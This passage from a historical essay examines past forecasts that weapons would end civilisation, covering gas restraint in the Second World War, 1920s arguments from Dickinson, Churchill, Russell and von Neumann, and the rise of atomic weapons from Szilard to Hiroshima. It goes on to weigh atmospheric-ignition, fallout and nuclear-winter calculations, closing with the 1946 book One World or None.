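Several leaders nevertheless wanted to use gas. Aspects of History's *Churchill and Mustard Gas* says that Churchill proposed it many times and that advisers usually dissuaded him. In 1944 British officials considered gassing the launch sites of the flying bombs aimed at London, but the Allied commander, General Eisenhower, opposed it. That autumn two senior Nazis, Robert Ley and Joseph Goebbels, urged Hitler to use nerve gas. The armaments minister, Albert Speer, recalled that Hitler hinted at using it against Soviet troops and dropped the subject when nobody at the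 meeting agreed. After the bombing of Dresden, Goebbels demanded nerve gas attacks on Britain.

Hitler's restraint is especially hard to explain. Some historians point to his being gassed in 1918, but the University of Texas' *The Military Conflict* calls the proposed explanations speculative. A moral objection to gas cannot be the reason, since his government used it to murder about a million people at Auschwitz alone, most of them Jews.

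### How historians weigh the reasons

In *Norms and Deterrence*, the political scientists Price and Tannenwald find near agreement among historians on three reasons gas was not used: mutual threats of retaliation, a general abhorrence of gas backed by public opinion and the Protocol, and armed forces that were not ready to use it. They argue that deterrence alone is not enough to explain the restraint, because governments bombed each other's cities with fire and accepted the reprisals. In their view, governments feared reprisals with gas more because treaties and public statements had already set it apart as a weapon they hesitated to use. Abhorrence also helps to explain why armies were unready.

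Their best example is the United States, which did not use gas against Japanese troops in caves and tunnels even though, they say, it had no retaliation to fear. That is slightly overstated, because American planners set aside gas for the invasion of Japan in case the Japanese used it first. But Japan could not have gassed American cities, so the example still counts against the theory that deterrence alone prevented the use of gas.

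Italy had accepted the Protocol, but in 1935–36 its aircraft dropped mustard gas on Ethiopians who had little protection and could not retaliate with gas. The League of Nations did little more than ask both sides to obey the rules of war. In April 1936 Baldwin asked what guarantee remained that a country willing to use gas in Africa would not use it in Europe. Japan used gas against the Chinese between 1937 and 1945 but avoided using it against American and British forces. The legal and moral rule against gas seems to have held best when the other side could retaliate.

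For these reasons, nobody tried to gas a large city during the war, so London's survival does not disprove Halsbury's forecast. The evidence against his figure of 42 tons comes from places where armies did use gas. British tests found that a gas bomb was about as likely to kill as an explosive bomb of the same size. Explosives dropped on crowded parts of London in 1940–41 killed 4.5 people per ton, and at that rate 42 tons of gas would have killed about 190. Without masks or shelter, the number could have been many times higher and still a tiny fraction of London's population.

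In 1945 the Chemical Warfare Service estimated that a long campaign of heavy gas bombing could cause five to ten million casualties in Japan. The Service was the weapon's keenest advocate, and its estimate counted the injured as well as the dead. If 1 in 40 had died, as among British mustard gas casualties, there would have been 125,000 to 250,000 deaths. If 1 in 4 had died, as among casualties of the early gas clouds, there would have been 1.25 to 2.5 million.

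## The growth of weapons as an argument, and the dispute over atomic energy

Halsbury named a weapon and a quantity, so critics could check his forecast against casualty records. Other writers of the 1920s argued from the growth of weapons in general. Their reasoning had three premises and a conclusion:

1. Science keeps giving armies more destructive weapons.
2. Human judgment does not improve at the same rate, so governments will go on fighting wars.
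3. A government that fears defeat will use any weapon it has.
4. Sooner or later, therefore, a war will destroy civilization.

The conclusion does not quite follow. A quantity can grow forever without passing a given level. For example, the sum of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on keeps growing but never passes 1. A forecaster also has to show that weapons will become powerful enough to end civilization, and that they will do so before governments change.

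### Four versions, 1923 to 1955

In his 1923 book *War*, the Cambridge political thinker Goldsworthy Lowes Dickinson wrote, "If mankind does not end war, war will end mankind." He admitted that this had been false in every earlier age but said that science had made it true. He did no calculation of his own and relied on alarming statements by others. A former war minister, Seely, had said that a gas raid could cheaply kill a hundred thousand people, and the inventor Thomas Edison had said that aircraft could poison the millions of people in London in three hours. The record of gas in the First World War gives little support to either claim.

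Dickinson was more original in explaining why arsenals keep growing. In March 1922 a member of Parliament complained that France was spending four times as much as Britain on its air force, and asked for a British force stronger than the French one. Dickinson pointed out that the French would reason the same way. Since two countries cannot each be stronger than the other, every increase on one side leads to a larger one on the other. He also thought no rule of war would last once a country believed it could win by breaking it.

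In the magazine article *Shall we all commit suicide?*, Churchill (1924) gave reasons why people had not already exterminated one another. In the Stone Age they had only clubs, and their enemies were few and hard to find. Later, armies were hard to feed and governments were insecure. By the twentieth century, railways, credit, mass education and the press had removed these limits, and whole nations could fight for years. If the First World War had continued into 1919, he wrote, the Allies would have attacked Germany with thousands of aircraft and a gas that only a secret mask could keep out. He argued that mankind had not become noticeably more virtuous, but now had "the tools by which it can unfailingly accomplish its own extermination".

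That claim about 1924 was false, because no combination of the gas, bombs and shells then in existence could have killed everyone on Earth. Churchill's guesses about the future were better. He asked whether a bomb "no bigger than an orange" might one day have the force of a thousand tons of cordite, an explosive used in guns, and destroy a town. He reprinted the article in *Thoughts and Adventures* (1932), and the publisher of the 1947 edition wrote that this foreboding no longer needed justification. The plutonium core of the Nagasaki bomb was about the size of an orange, although the whole bomb weighed more than four tons.

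But the orange-sized bomb was one item in a long list. Churchill also wondered about pilotless aircraft, which Germany used in 1944, and about electrical rays that could bring down aircraft, which neither side had in the Second World War. A writer who raises many possibilities as questions, without dates, will probably get some right. He also considered a discovery that would reverse the trend toward more powerful weapons. If radio waves could set off explosives from a distance, armies would have to go back to swords and spears. He had heard that physicists did not expect this.

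Russell (1924), in *Icarus or The Future of Science*, tried to explain why judgment lags behind power. Wolves need a fierce appetite because their food is scarce, but dogs, which inherited it, overeat when food is plentiful. Russell thought human instincts for power and rivalry were similarly out of balance with modern conditions, and that the result was too much fighting. He argued that science made this worse, because telegraphs, railways and cheap newspapers let a few leaders direct organizations of millions of people, and almost all of these organizations were national. In his account, inventions strengthen collective hatred as well as the means of acting on it, so his argument did not depend on human nature staying the same while weapons improve. He named no particular weapon as the one that would destroy civilization.

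The mathematician John von Neumann (1955), whose computer had been used to develop the hydrogen bomb, argued in *Can We Survive Technology?* that earlier generations had absorbed the shocks of new technology by spreading out. Human habits and reaction times fix how long most activities take, so people had used faster machines to operate over larger areas in the same time. By the 1950s those areas were close to the size of the Earth, and there was no more room to expand. He saw the same problem in war. In 1940 Russia was the only country in Europe large enough to suffer a major defeat and keep fighting. Soon, he thought, existing nations would be as unstable in war as a country the size of Manhattan would have been in 1900.

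Von Neumann rejected banning the most dangerous inventions because he thought useful and harmful techniques were too closely related and military rivals would have every reason to cheat. "For progress there is no cure", he wrote, and he recommended patience and a long series of small, correct decisions.

He was also the most careful of the four about prediction. He expected the crisis to grow far beyond earlier patterns by 1980, but thought it would be presumptuous to say firmly whether war would come. He noted that people had several times believed war had become too destructive to fight, and had fought anyway. This time the danger seemed to him "real rather than apparent". He had better grounds for saying so than Dickinson or Churchill, because the United States had already tested the weapon he feared.

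### Evidence that could have counted against the argument

None of the four said when civilization would end. If civilization survived a great war, a defender of the argument could answer that weapons were not yet powerful enough, and if peace lasted, that the war had not come yet.

Critics could still attack the premises. A physical limit on explosives would have weakened the first, and a long period without wars between great powers would have weakened the second. Germany provided some evidence against the third in 1945, when its government was losing the war but did not use its nerve gas. Dickinson might have replied that gas could no longer have won the war for Germany. His own version was easier to test. He wrote that when the military preparation he saw around him finally led to war, the result would be "the end of civilised man", but civilization survived that war, which began in 1939.

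The first premise also led some people to predict peace. Lynskey, in *How Literature Predicted and Portrayed the Atom Bomb*, quotes Alfred Nobel, the inventor of dynamite, telling a pacifist in 1891 that nations would disband their armies once two army corps could annihilate each other in a second. Edison argued in 1921 that governments should keep making more terrible weapons for this reason. The American writer Pierrepoint Noyes took the opposite view in his 1927 novel *The Pallid Giant*. In the novel, an ancient race has a ray that allows neither defense nor retaliation, and each side uses it out of fear that the other will do so first. Nobel and Noyes both expected weapons to become more destructive, but they disagreed about how frightened governments behave, which evidence of increasing firepower could not settle.

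### Soddy's energy and Wells's bomb

No weapon known in the 1920s could end civilization, but physicists already knew of a source of energy that might be powerful enough. In 1902 Ernest Rutherford and the chemist Frederick Soddy found that radioactive atoms spontaneously turn into other elements. The atoms released an enormous amount of energy for the amount of material. Soddy told the public that whoever controlled this energy could turn the world into a Garden of Eden or own a weapon able to destroy the Earth.

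Wells dedicated his novel *The World Set Free* (1914) to Soddy's work. According to Lynskey, it contains the first use of the phrase "atomic bomb". In 1933, a scientist called Holsten learns to make elements radioactive, and his discovery leads to a world war in 1956. The survivors are so shocked that they form a world government and end war. Wells had no idea how such a bomb could work, and he misunderstood radioactive decay, so his bombs go on exploding indefinitely. Rutherford found the book "interesting" but implausible.

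Wells was right about the bomb and roughly right about the order of events, although the real bomb came eleven years before his fictional war. He had a sound physical reason to think that atoms held the energy, but he could only imagine the method and the dates. A reader in 1914 could not have known that his date of 1933 was a better guess than 1983.

### Haldane's two limits

In *Callinicus*, Haldane considered chemical explosives and then atomic ones. He was right about chemical explosives but badly wrong about how soon atomic explosives would arrive.

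He wrote that chemical explosives had little chance of becoming much more effective. Chemists knew fairly well the most energy a chemical reaction could release, so a future explosive might be "about twice as destructive" as the best of his day, and would probably be less stable. This prediction has held up well. RDX and HMX, two of the most powerful explosives armies have adopted since, are less than twice as powerful as the same weight of TNT.

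Haldane's limit applies to every chemical explosive, including those nobody has invented. They all release energy by breaking the bonds between atoms and forming new ones, and chemists can measure the energy of those bonds. The limit therefore also applied to Churchill's bomb. A ball of explosive the size of an orange weighs about half a kilogram. To match a thousand tons of cordite, it would need about two million times as much energy per kilogram, which no chemical could supply.

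Haldane wrote that if people could use the forces inside the atom, he knew of nothing except "divine intervention" that would save humanity from annihilation. But he thought this was a long way off. Physicists could only fire particles at atomic nuclei, and perhaps one in a million hit. He compared this to firing keys at a safe door from a machine gun a mile away, which occasionally opened the safe but wasted a huge number of keys. Improving the aim would require apparatus as small as the atom, which chemists could not build because even their molecules were much too large. He predicted that the problem would still be unsolved when a successor of his was lecturing to a party on holiday on the moon, though he did not think it "ultimately insoluble".

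The first atomic bomb exploded 20 years after the book appeared and 24 years before anyone walked on the moon, which tourists have yet to visit.

Haldane's two limits rest on different kinds of knowledge. For chemical explosives, he knew how much energy was available, and it was too little. He knew that atoms held more than enough, but not how to release it. He considered the methods he could think of, found that each required impossibly small tools, and concluded that the problem would take a very long time to solve. But the discovery of a method he hadn't considered could remove the obstacle, and he had no way to estimate when that would happen.

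He cannot fairly be blamed for missing the solution, which depended on a particle nobody had yet detected. His mistake was to predict the order in which developments would come from the fact that he saw no way to do this.

### Rutherford's moonshine and Szilard's chain

In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, working in Rutherford's laboratory, split lithium nuclei with a beam of protons, the positively charged particles found in every nucleus. Each nucleus that split released about 17 million electron volts, the unit physicists use for the energy of single particles. The proton that split it had needed only about half a million. This looks like a large profit until the misses are counted. If one proton in a million hit, as Haldane had guessed for the particles of his day, the sum would be:

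energy spent: 1,000,000 × 500,000 = 500 billion electron volts

energy released: 1 × 17,000,000 = 17 million electron volts

The experimenters would get back about one part in 30,000 of what they put in.

On 11 September 1933 Rutherford told the British Association, a scientific society, that bombarding atoms with protons was "a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy". According to the report in The Times, quoted in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), he added that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". The first statement was correct, but the second generalized from the failure of proton beams to the failure of every method. Newspapers went further. Under the words "A theory exploded", the Otago Daily Times printed a cable, *Splitting of the Atom* (1933), which said that experiments had proved such hopes to be moonshine.

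Rutherford may not have believed what he said. The historian John Jenkin, whom Backreaction quotes, argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might release the energy and deliberately dismissed the idea to delay a terrible new weapon for as long as possible. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also mentions his fear that the energy might be released before the world's peoples had learned to live in peace. If Jenkin is right, the remark was not a real forecast and would not be a good example of an expert's bad prediction. But Rutherford could have feared such a weapon and still doubted that anyone could build it. *The Power of the Atom* reported that he had expressed similar doubts in 1923, nine years before the neutron was discovered.

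Leo Szilard, then a refugee from Germany living in London, read the report of Rutherford's speech and was irritated by it. He later recalled that the answer came to him as he waited for a traffic light. A neutron has no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel it as it repels a proton. If some element released two neutrons when hit by one, those two could split two more nuclei and release four neutrons, then eight, and so on. Each hit would supply the neutrons for the next ones, so nobody would need to aim better.

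Doubling makes such a reaction extremely fast. After 80 doublings, about 2.4 million million million million nuclei would have split, roughly the number in a kilogram of uranium. In a bomb, the whole process takes about a millionth of a second.

Szilard applied for a patent in 1934 and later assigned it to the British navy to keep it secret. He did not know which element would work, and he tried several without success. In December 1938 he told the navy that the patent no longer seemed worth keeping.

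That same month the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium, an element a little over half as heavy as uranium, in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the uranium nucleus had split into two large pieces, and called the process fission. Early in 1939 several laboratories, including one where Szilard was working, showed that a splitting nucleus also releases two or three neutrons. Rutherford had died in 1937. Europhysics News (2011) notes that his remark is true of a single reaction, but that a chain reaction changes the situation completely.

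Enrico Fermi's group in Rome had already split uranium in 1934, but thought they had made new, heavier elements. No one interpreted the evidence correctly for more than four years, so even someone with full access to the research of the time could easily have been wrong about the date of this discovery by several years.

### From ten-ton bombs to megatons

The energy of a large explosion is usually given as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount. Measured this way, the largest bombs grew as follows.

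| Weapon | Year | Tons of TNT | Times the one above |
|---|---|---|---|
| British "Grand Slam", the heaviest conventional bomb used in the war | 1945 | about 6.5 | |
| Hiroshima bomb | 1945 | about 15,000 | 2,300 |
| First American hydrogen device | 1952 | 10.4 million | 690 |
| Largest bomb ever exploded, Soviet | 1961 | about 50 million | 5 |

Nobody could have predicted the second row by extending earlier figures. The heaviest German bomb dropped on London in the First World War weighed one ton, and the Grand Slam weighed ten. Engineers achieved this tenfold increase over 27 years mainly by building bigger bombs and aircraft to carry them. At that pace, a bomb as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima would have arrived around 2036, but it was dropped less than five months after the Grand Slam was first used.

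These figures overstate the increase in destruction, because the distance at which a blast can wreck a building grows only with the cube root of the bomb's energy. A bomb 2,300 times as powerful does the same damage about 13 times as far away, over an area about 170 times as large. The first hydrogen device released 690 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb, but could have flattened an area only about 80 times as large. Fire and radioactive fallout do not follow this rule, and fallout can reach much farther.

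The Hiroshima bomb killed between 70,000 and 140,000 people by the end of 1945, roughly as many as the firebombing of Tokyo five months earlier, but it needed only one bomber instead of almost 300. The hydrogen bomb then exceeded anything an air fleet could do. The device tested in 1952 released about nineteen times as much energy as all the British and American bombs aimed at German cities would have released even if their entire weight had been TNT.

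No country has exploded a larger bomb than the one tested in 1961. Both superpowers replaced their biggest weapons with smaller warheads on more accurate missiles, because they had no use for a bomb more powerful than any target required. Dickinson had written that there was no limit to the destructive powers of science. There may be no practical physical limit to the size of a hydrogen bomb, but bombs stopped growing because armies didn't want larger ones.

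### Direction, timing and outcome

In 1924 a careful writer had good reason to predict, correctly, that governments would eventually own far more destructive weapons. States had begun paying scientists to develop them, rival states had reasons to keep up, and physicists had measured far more energy in the atom than chemical reactions could release. The prediction did not depend on any particular invention.

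The same facts did not show when a new technology would arrive. Dickinson and Churchill wrote as if weapons that could exterminate mankind already existed, at least two decades too soon, while Haldane put atomic energy much too far in the future. Von Neumann had seen all this happen and still misjudged another technology. He expected that within a few decades people would be deliberately changing the climate on a scale hard to imagine in 1955, and that this might make nuclear weapons seem a simple problem. Seventy years later, no government has done so. When a technology depends on a method nobody has found yet, that method may arrive in five years or never, and the steepness of the earlier trend does not help predict which.

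The growth of weapons alone could not show whether civilization would end, since that also depends on whether governments use the weapons and whether the survivors recover. The Second World War killed more than 60 million people, six times the number of soldiers who died in the First, and ended with two atomic bombings. Within ten years, most of the countries that had fought in it were producing more than they had before the war.

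## Calculations of whether nuclear explosions could end life on Earth

After 1942, scientists studied whether nuclear explosions could kill people far from any target by setting fire to the air, spreading radioactive dust around the world, or filling the upper atmosphere with smoke. In each case they made calculations that others could check, whereas Dickinson and Churchill had never explained how a war would kill people so far away.

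### Setting fire to the air

In the summer of 1942, a small group of physicists met at Berkeley, California, to discuss atomic bombs. One of them, Edward Teller, asked what such a bomb would do to the air. Nearly four-fifths of air is nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse. If a bomb made the air hot enough for some nuclei to fuse, the heat from those reactions might make nearby nuclei fuse too, and the reaction could spread around the Earth.

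J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to be director of the Los Alamos laboratory, went to warn his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile Hans Bethe, later the head of theoretical physics at Los Alamos, worked out how easily nitrogen nuclei would fuse. He found it "just incredibly unlikely", as he recalled in a 1991 interview with Horgan (*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*).

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller gave the full argument in a secret Los Alamos paper of 1946, a year after the first bomb exploded. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, explain how it worked. The three men compared two rates at each temperature. Hot air gains energy when nitrogen nuclei fuse. It loses energy because its fast-moving electrons give off X-rays, which pass through the surrounding air without heating it much. The fire can spread only if the gain is larger than the loss,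 so they calculated a safety factor:

safety factor = energy lost per second ÷ energy gained per second

"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" (1946) calculated a safety factor, the ratio of the energy that heated air loses to the energy that fusion releases in it. If the ratio is above 1, the reaction dies out. Where the physics was uncertain, the paper used the more dangerous assumption. For example, it counted every reaction as releasing 17.7 million electron volts, the maximum possible, and one version of the calculation assumed that two nuclei fused whenever they touched. The losses still exceeded the energy released at every temperature, but the safety factor fell as the air grew hotter, reaching about 1.6 at a little over 100 billion degrees.

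No bomb could heat enough air to 100 billion degrees, the temperature at which the margin was 1.6. Heating the paper's ball of air, 57 meters in radius, to that temperature would take roughly 500 times the energy of the largest bomb ever exploded. Wiescher and Langanke estimate that real explosions heat air to a few million degrees. In a ball of hot air as large as the paper's, the X-rays would also collide with electrons on their way out and carry off more energy. The main calculation left out this extra loss, so it overstated the danger.

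Konopinski, Marvin and Teller left open a distant chance that some more complicated kind of burning could keep itself going, and they wanted more research because nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge in Tennessee built an accelerator to measure this. According to Wiescher and Langanke, the physicists found fusion less likely than Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had assumed. For security reasons, nobody told the physicists directly why the government wanted the measurements.

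When the first bomb exploded in July 1945, the physicists had Bethe's calculations but not these measurements. Wiescher and Langanke therefore think that nobody could yet have called ignition impossible. Bethe told Horgan that he had been completely certain, and that Enrico Fermi had offered bets on the end of the world only to relieve the tension. In public Bethe was more cautious at first, telling a Senate committee soon after the war that igniting the air or the sea seemed "extremely unlikely", according to Time. By 1976 he was writing that "it is simply impossible", in a letter quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. The Oak Ridge measurements and hundreds of further explosions had by then given him better grounds for saying so.

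### Compton's three in a million

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published a conversation with Compton in The American Weekly. She reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than "approximately three in one million", and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Later writers have misquoted the figure, such as Horgan, who gives the odds as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

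The figure cannot have come from the energy balance, which gives a ratio of losses to gains, not a probability. The physicist Adrian Kent asked Bethe about the figure in 2000. According to Kent's paper *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head". Bethe had earlier blamed Buck for misunderstanding Compton. Kent thinks Compton probably did give Buck the figure, because as far as he knows Compton never corrected her.

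If so, the remark is evidence of how much risk Compton would accept. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all gives an expected toll of about 7,000 deaths, not counting anyone born later. Kent objects to physicists deciding such limits for themselves. He wants society to agree on an acceptable risk well before an experiment, with advice from experts who have no stake in the experiment.

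### Castle Bravo and flawed arguments

In the Castle Bravo test of 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll. Its designers had predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it reached 15. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) traces the error to lithium-7, one of the materials in the bomb. The designers' model left out the energy from lithium-7, which turned out to be most of the total. The designers were experts who understood the underlying theory and knew that a mistake could kill people. Rechecking their arithmetic would not have revealed the error, because their equations did not include the lithium-7 reaction.

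The Bravo explosion was almost twice as large as the top of the predicted range. An error that large would have exceeded a safety factor of 1.6. The ignition argument was more secure than the Bravo prediction because it did not depend on that factor alone. Its assumptions also exaggerated the danger, and ignition required far more energy than any bomb releases.

Ord and colleagues draw a general lesson about very small probabilities. A calculation gives the chance of a catastrophe if the calculation is sound. The real chance has to include the possibility that it is not:

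chance of catastrophe = (chance the argument is sound × chance of catastrophe if it is sound) + (chance the argument is flawed × chance of catastrophe if it is flawed)

Suppose a safety study puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million, but there is a 1 percent chance that the study contains a serious flaw. The overall chance of catastrophe then depends mostly on how likely catastrophe would be if the study is flawed.

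| Chance of catastrophe if the study is flawed | Total chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 91,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 500,000 |

In the second row, the possible flaw accounts for 99 percent of the risk and the study's own estimate for 1 percent. In the last row, the possible flaw still accounts for half.

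A 1 percent chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The chance of catastrophe if the argument fails is much harder to estimate, and they admit that people often have very little idea what number to use.

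This is one way to interpret a figure like Compton's. A physicist in 1945 might have allowed a 1 in 1,000 chance that Bethe had overlooked something, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that the air would ignite if he had. Multiplied, these give one in a million. Such a number measures confidence in an argument, though Bethe would have said that the physics ruled out ignition.

One objection is that this reasoning could rule out any action, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two risks cancel out. They also recommend adding independent arguments, because a mistake in one is unlikely to affect the others.

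The formula also lowers very confident predictions of disaster. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 99 percent if an argument is sound and 10 percent if it is flawed, and the argument has a 30 percent chance of being flawed. The overall chance of catastrophe is then about 72 percent. Baldwin, who was certain that the next war would wipe out European civilization, did not allow for the chance that his reasoning was flawed.

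### Cobalt and worldwide fallout

Fallout from Castle Bravo reached inhabited islands as well as the Japanese fishing boat, one of whose crew died. Scientists at Los Alamos had begun estimating the global effects of fallout years earlier. Reines (1947), in *Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere*, warned that his result was probably accurate only to within a factor of 20, so an estimate of 100 units could mean anything from 5 to 2,000. He suggested letting a meteorologist determine how well air mixes between the northern and southern hemispheres.

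Fallout from ordinary nuclear weapons is most dangerous at first. As a rough rule, its radiation falls to a tenth with each sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion. After two weeks it is about a thousandth as strong as it was after one hour, so people in a good shelter can wait for the worst to pass. In a radio discussion in February 1950, Szilard pointed out that a hydrogen bomb could be made to produce radioactive cobalt, which takes more than five years to lose half its strength, too long for anyone to stay in a shelter. He was warning about where weapons research was heading and did not want anyone to build the bomb.

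James Arnold, a chemist at the University of Chicago, checked the claim and published his results in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists later that year. He found that killing everyone on Earth this way was possible in principle, but would take an enormous weight of material and a long effort by a major country. He also doubted that the dust would spread evenly.

Halsbury's calculation for poison gas had the same weakness, because he too divided a total quantity over a whole area. Assuming an even spread was somewhat less unreasonable for cobalt, which stays dangerous long enough for winds to carry it around the world, but rain would wash much of it down in patches, leaving some places with far less than a lethal dose. In Palladium, Landau-Taylor concludes that covering the entire globe is effectively impossible, and adds that nobody ever built a cobalt bomb.

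"Impossible" is too strong if it means that bomb products cannot reach every part of the world. Wiescher and Langanke note that nuclear tests had doubled the share of radioactive carbon in the atmosphere by the 1960s. However, that carbon spread as a gas, and dust falls out of the air much sooner. Because fallout is uneven, an attacker would need more material, perhaps much more, but some amount might still be enough.

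Szilard's idea reached the public through Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach* (1957). Brians, in *Nuclear Holocausts*, calls it one of the few books about nuclear war to find a broad audience. In the story, countries in the northern hemisphere have fought a war with cobalt bombs. The fallout drifts south month by month, and the people of Melbourne wait for it to kill them. The plot requires cobalt because ordinary fallout would have lost most of its radioactivity before it reached Australia. It also requires every inhabited place to receive a lethal dose.

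Teller became the best-known scientist on the other side. In *Our Nuclear Future* (1958), he and the physicist Albert Latter argued that fallout from weapons tests exposed people to much less radiation than they already received from rocks and cosmic rays. He later argued that shelters and stored food would allow the United States to survive a nuclear war and rebuild.

Teller was right that the average dose from tests was small. In 1963, the worst year, it was about 0.11 millisieverts, roughly a twentieth of what people receive from natural sources. A dose fifty times as large would cause additional cancers but would still be hundreds of times smaller than one that kills within weeks. This supports Teller's view that ordinary fallout would not kill everyone on Earth. But the average dose doesn't show the danger in the region around the explosions, where fallout could kill people far beyond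 the reach of the blast. His case for recovery also depended on working farms and transport, and on shelters that the country had mostly not built.

### Soot and nuclear winter

In December 1983 Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan reported in the journal Science that smoke from burning cities could, by their calculations, block enough sunlight to keep much of the northern hemisphere's land far below freezing for months, even in summer. In a companion paper, the biologist Paul Ehrlich and colleagues wrote that they could not rule out human extinction.

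The argument for this "nuclear winter" depends on how high the smoke rises. Rain washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. The stratosphere, which begins roughly 10 to 15 kilometers up, has almost no rain, so soot can stay there for years. Black soot absorbs sunlight and heats the air around it, which can carry the soot higher. The ground grows colder, rainfall decreases and harvests fail.

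The 1983 climate model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, with no winds and no oceans to supply heat. In 1986 the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model and found much milder cooling, closer to autumn than to winter. They still considered the collapse of agriculture a serious danger but thought human extinction very improbable.

Two large fires have since provided partial tests. In 1991 retreating Iraqi troops set fire to hundreds of oil wells in Kuwait. Sagan had warned that the smoke might rise high enough to disrupt farming in Asia, but it stayed in the lower atmosphere. In 2017 smoke from Canadian wildfires did reach the stratosphere. Landau-Taylor counts both events against nuclear winter, because the 2017 smoke disappeared faster than the models predicted. But Schiff, in *Nuclear Winter Update*, cites satellite observations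 of the same smoke as evidence that soot can lift itself through the stratosphere. The 2017 smoke therefore supports the claim that soot can rise that high but weakens the claim that it would stay there for long. Neither fire burned a city, and both put far less smoke into the stratosphere than the larger war scenarios assume.

Landau-Taylor also complains that activists invented the models to frighten world leaders. Some of the scientists did campaign for disarmament, which is a good reason to check their assumptions but does not show that the assumptions are wrong. Newer models have not simply confirmed the milder results of 1986. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system* describes research that revived the subject starting in 2007. In a 2019 study it cites, temperatures in both hemispheres begin to fall within weeks of a large war and reach their lowest point two or three years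 later.

The main dispute now is about fires. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos simulated a war between India and Pakistan and found that little of the soot would reach the stratosphere. Critics replied that the team had chosen a suburban area with too little to burn. The amount of soot that matters is the product of several uncertain quantities:

soot in the stratosphere = fuel burned × share that becomes soot × share that reaches the stratosphere

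If each of the three could be half or double its best estimate, the answer could be anywhere from an eighth to eight times as large.

In a 2022 paper in Nature Food, Lili Xia and colleagues estimated how many people the remaining food could support after a nuclear war if countries stopped trading. With 5 million metric tons of soot in the stratosphere, they found that about 250 million people would die of hunger within two years. With 150 million tons, from a war between the United States and Russia, more than 5 billion would die. The larger figure is an estimate for one severe case, which assumes 4,400 nuclear explosions. Such a war could well end organized society across whole continents, but it would not cause human extinction, because more than a billion people would survive, with Australia and New Zealand among the better-fed countries.

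The most thorough recent review is the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which the US Congress requested. Its committee described four possible wars, involving 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. Even the largest is much smaller than many studied in the 1980s, partly because arsenals have shrunk and partly because the committee assumed that countries would use about half their weapons. The committee ran no models of its own and gave no death toll, and it left out fallout because of the terms of the study.

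The National Academies committee found that the climate science was relatively robust, but that much less was known about how modern cities burn and how societies would respond. It stressed that uncertainty grows with each step from the explosions to their effect on harvests. Four months after the report came out, Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, still described scientists as divided.

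No war has tested the larger estimates, so the absence of a nuclear winter since 1983 is not evidence against them. Some steps in the calculations can still be studied without a war. The committee recommended measuring how much fuel modern cities contain and what their fires emit. It also recommended asking research groups to run their models on the same set of hypothetical wars, so that researchers could trace differences in the results to particular assumptions.

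## The argument that nuclear war was certain without world government

In March 1946, seventeen scientists, generals and commentators argued in the book *One World or None* that countries would fight with atomic bombs unless a world authority took control of the bombs. Their argument addressed whether governments would start a nuclear war, while calculations of blast, fallout and smoke show only what such a war could do. The phrase "one world or none" had already appeared in the headline of The Nation's *Atom Bomb* (1945), an article published twelve days after the bombing of Hiroshima.

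*One World or None* was the first formal publication of the Federation of American Scientists, a group founded by scientists from the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb. The book cost a dollar and sold a hundred thousand copies, according to the federation's 2007 introduction, *Revisiting One World or None*.

### The five steps

The contributors wrote separate chapters, and none of them set out the whole argument. Put together, it had four premises and a conclusion:

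1. Other countries will soon have the bomb. The physicists Frederick Seitz and Hans Bethe thought almost any industrial country could be making bombs in about five years, without stealing any secrets.
2. No defense will stop it. Louis Ridenour, a radar expert, explained why even elaborate precautions would let many bombs through.
3. Rival countries will arm against each other. The chemist Harold Urey described this race, and Oppenheimer added that much more powerful bombs were possible.
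4. Armed rivals will sooner or later fight. Most of the contributors assumed this, and Einstein stated it openly.
5. Therefore only a world authority can prevent ruin. Einstein wanted it to have its own army, and Szilard wanted international inspectors to make sure that nobody built bombs.

Time's *World War III Preview*, a review of the book, reported that one bomb exploding above Gramercy Park in Manhattan would kill 300,000 people. General Arnold, the head of the American air force, calculated that bombers carrying atomic bombs could have done in one day all the damage his B-29s had done to Japan.

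Einstein had put the fourth step most plainly in The Atlantic Monthly in November 1945: "As long as there are sovereign nations possessing great power, war is inevitable." He said he was not trying to predict when war would come, and he did not expect it to end civilization. He thought perhaps two-thirds of mankind would die, but enough educated people and books would remain to start again.

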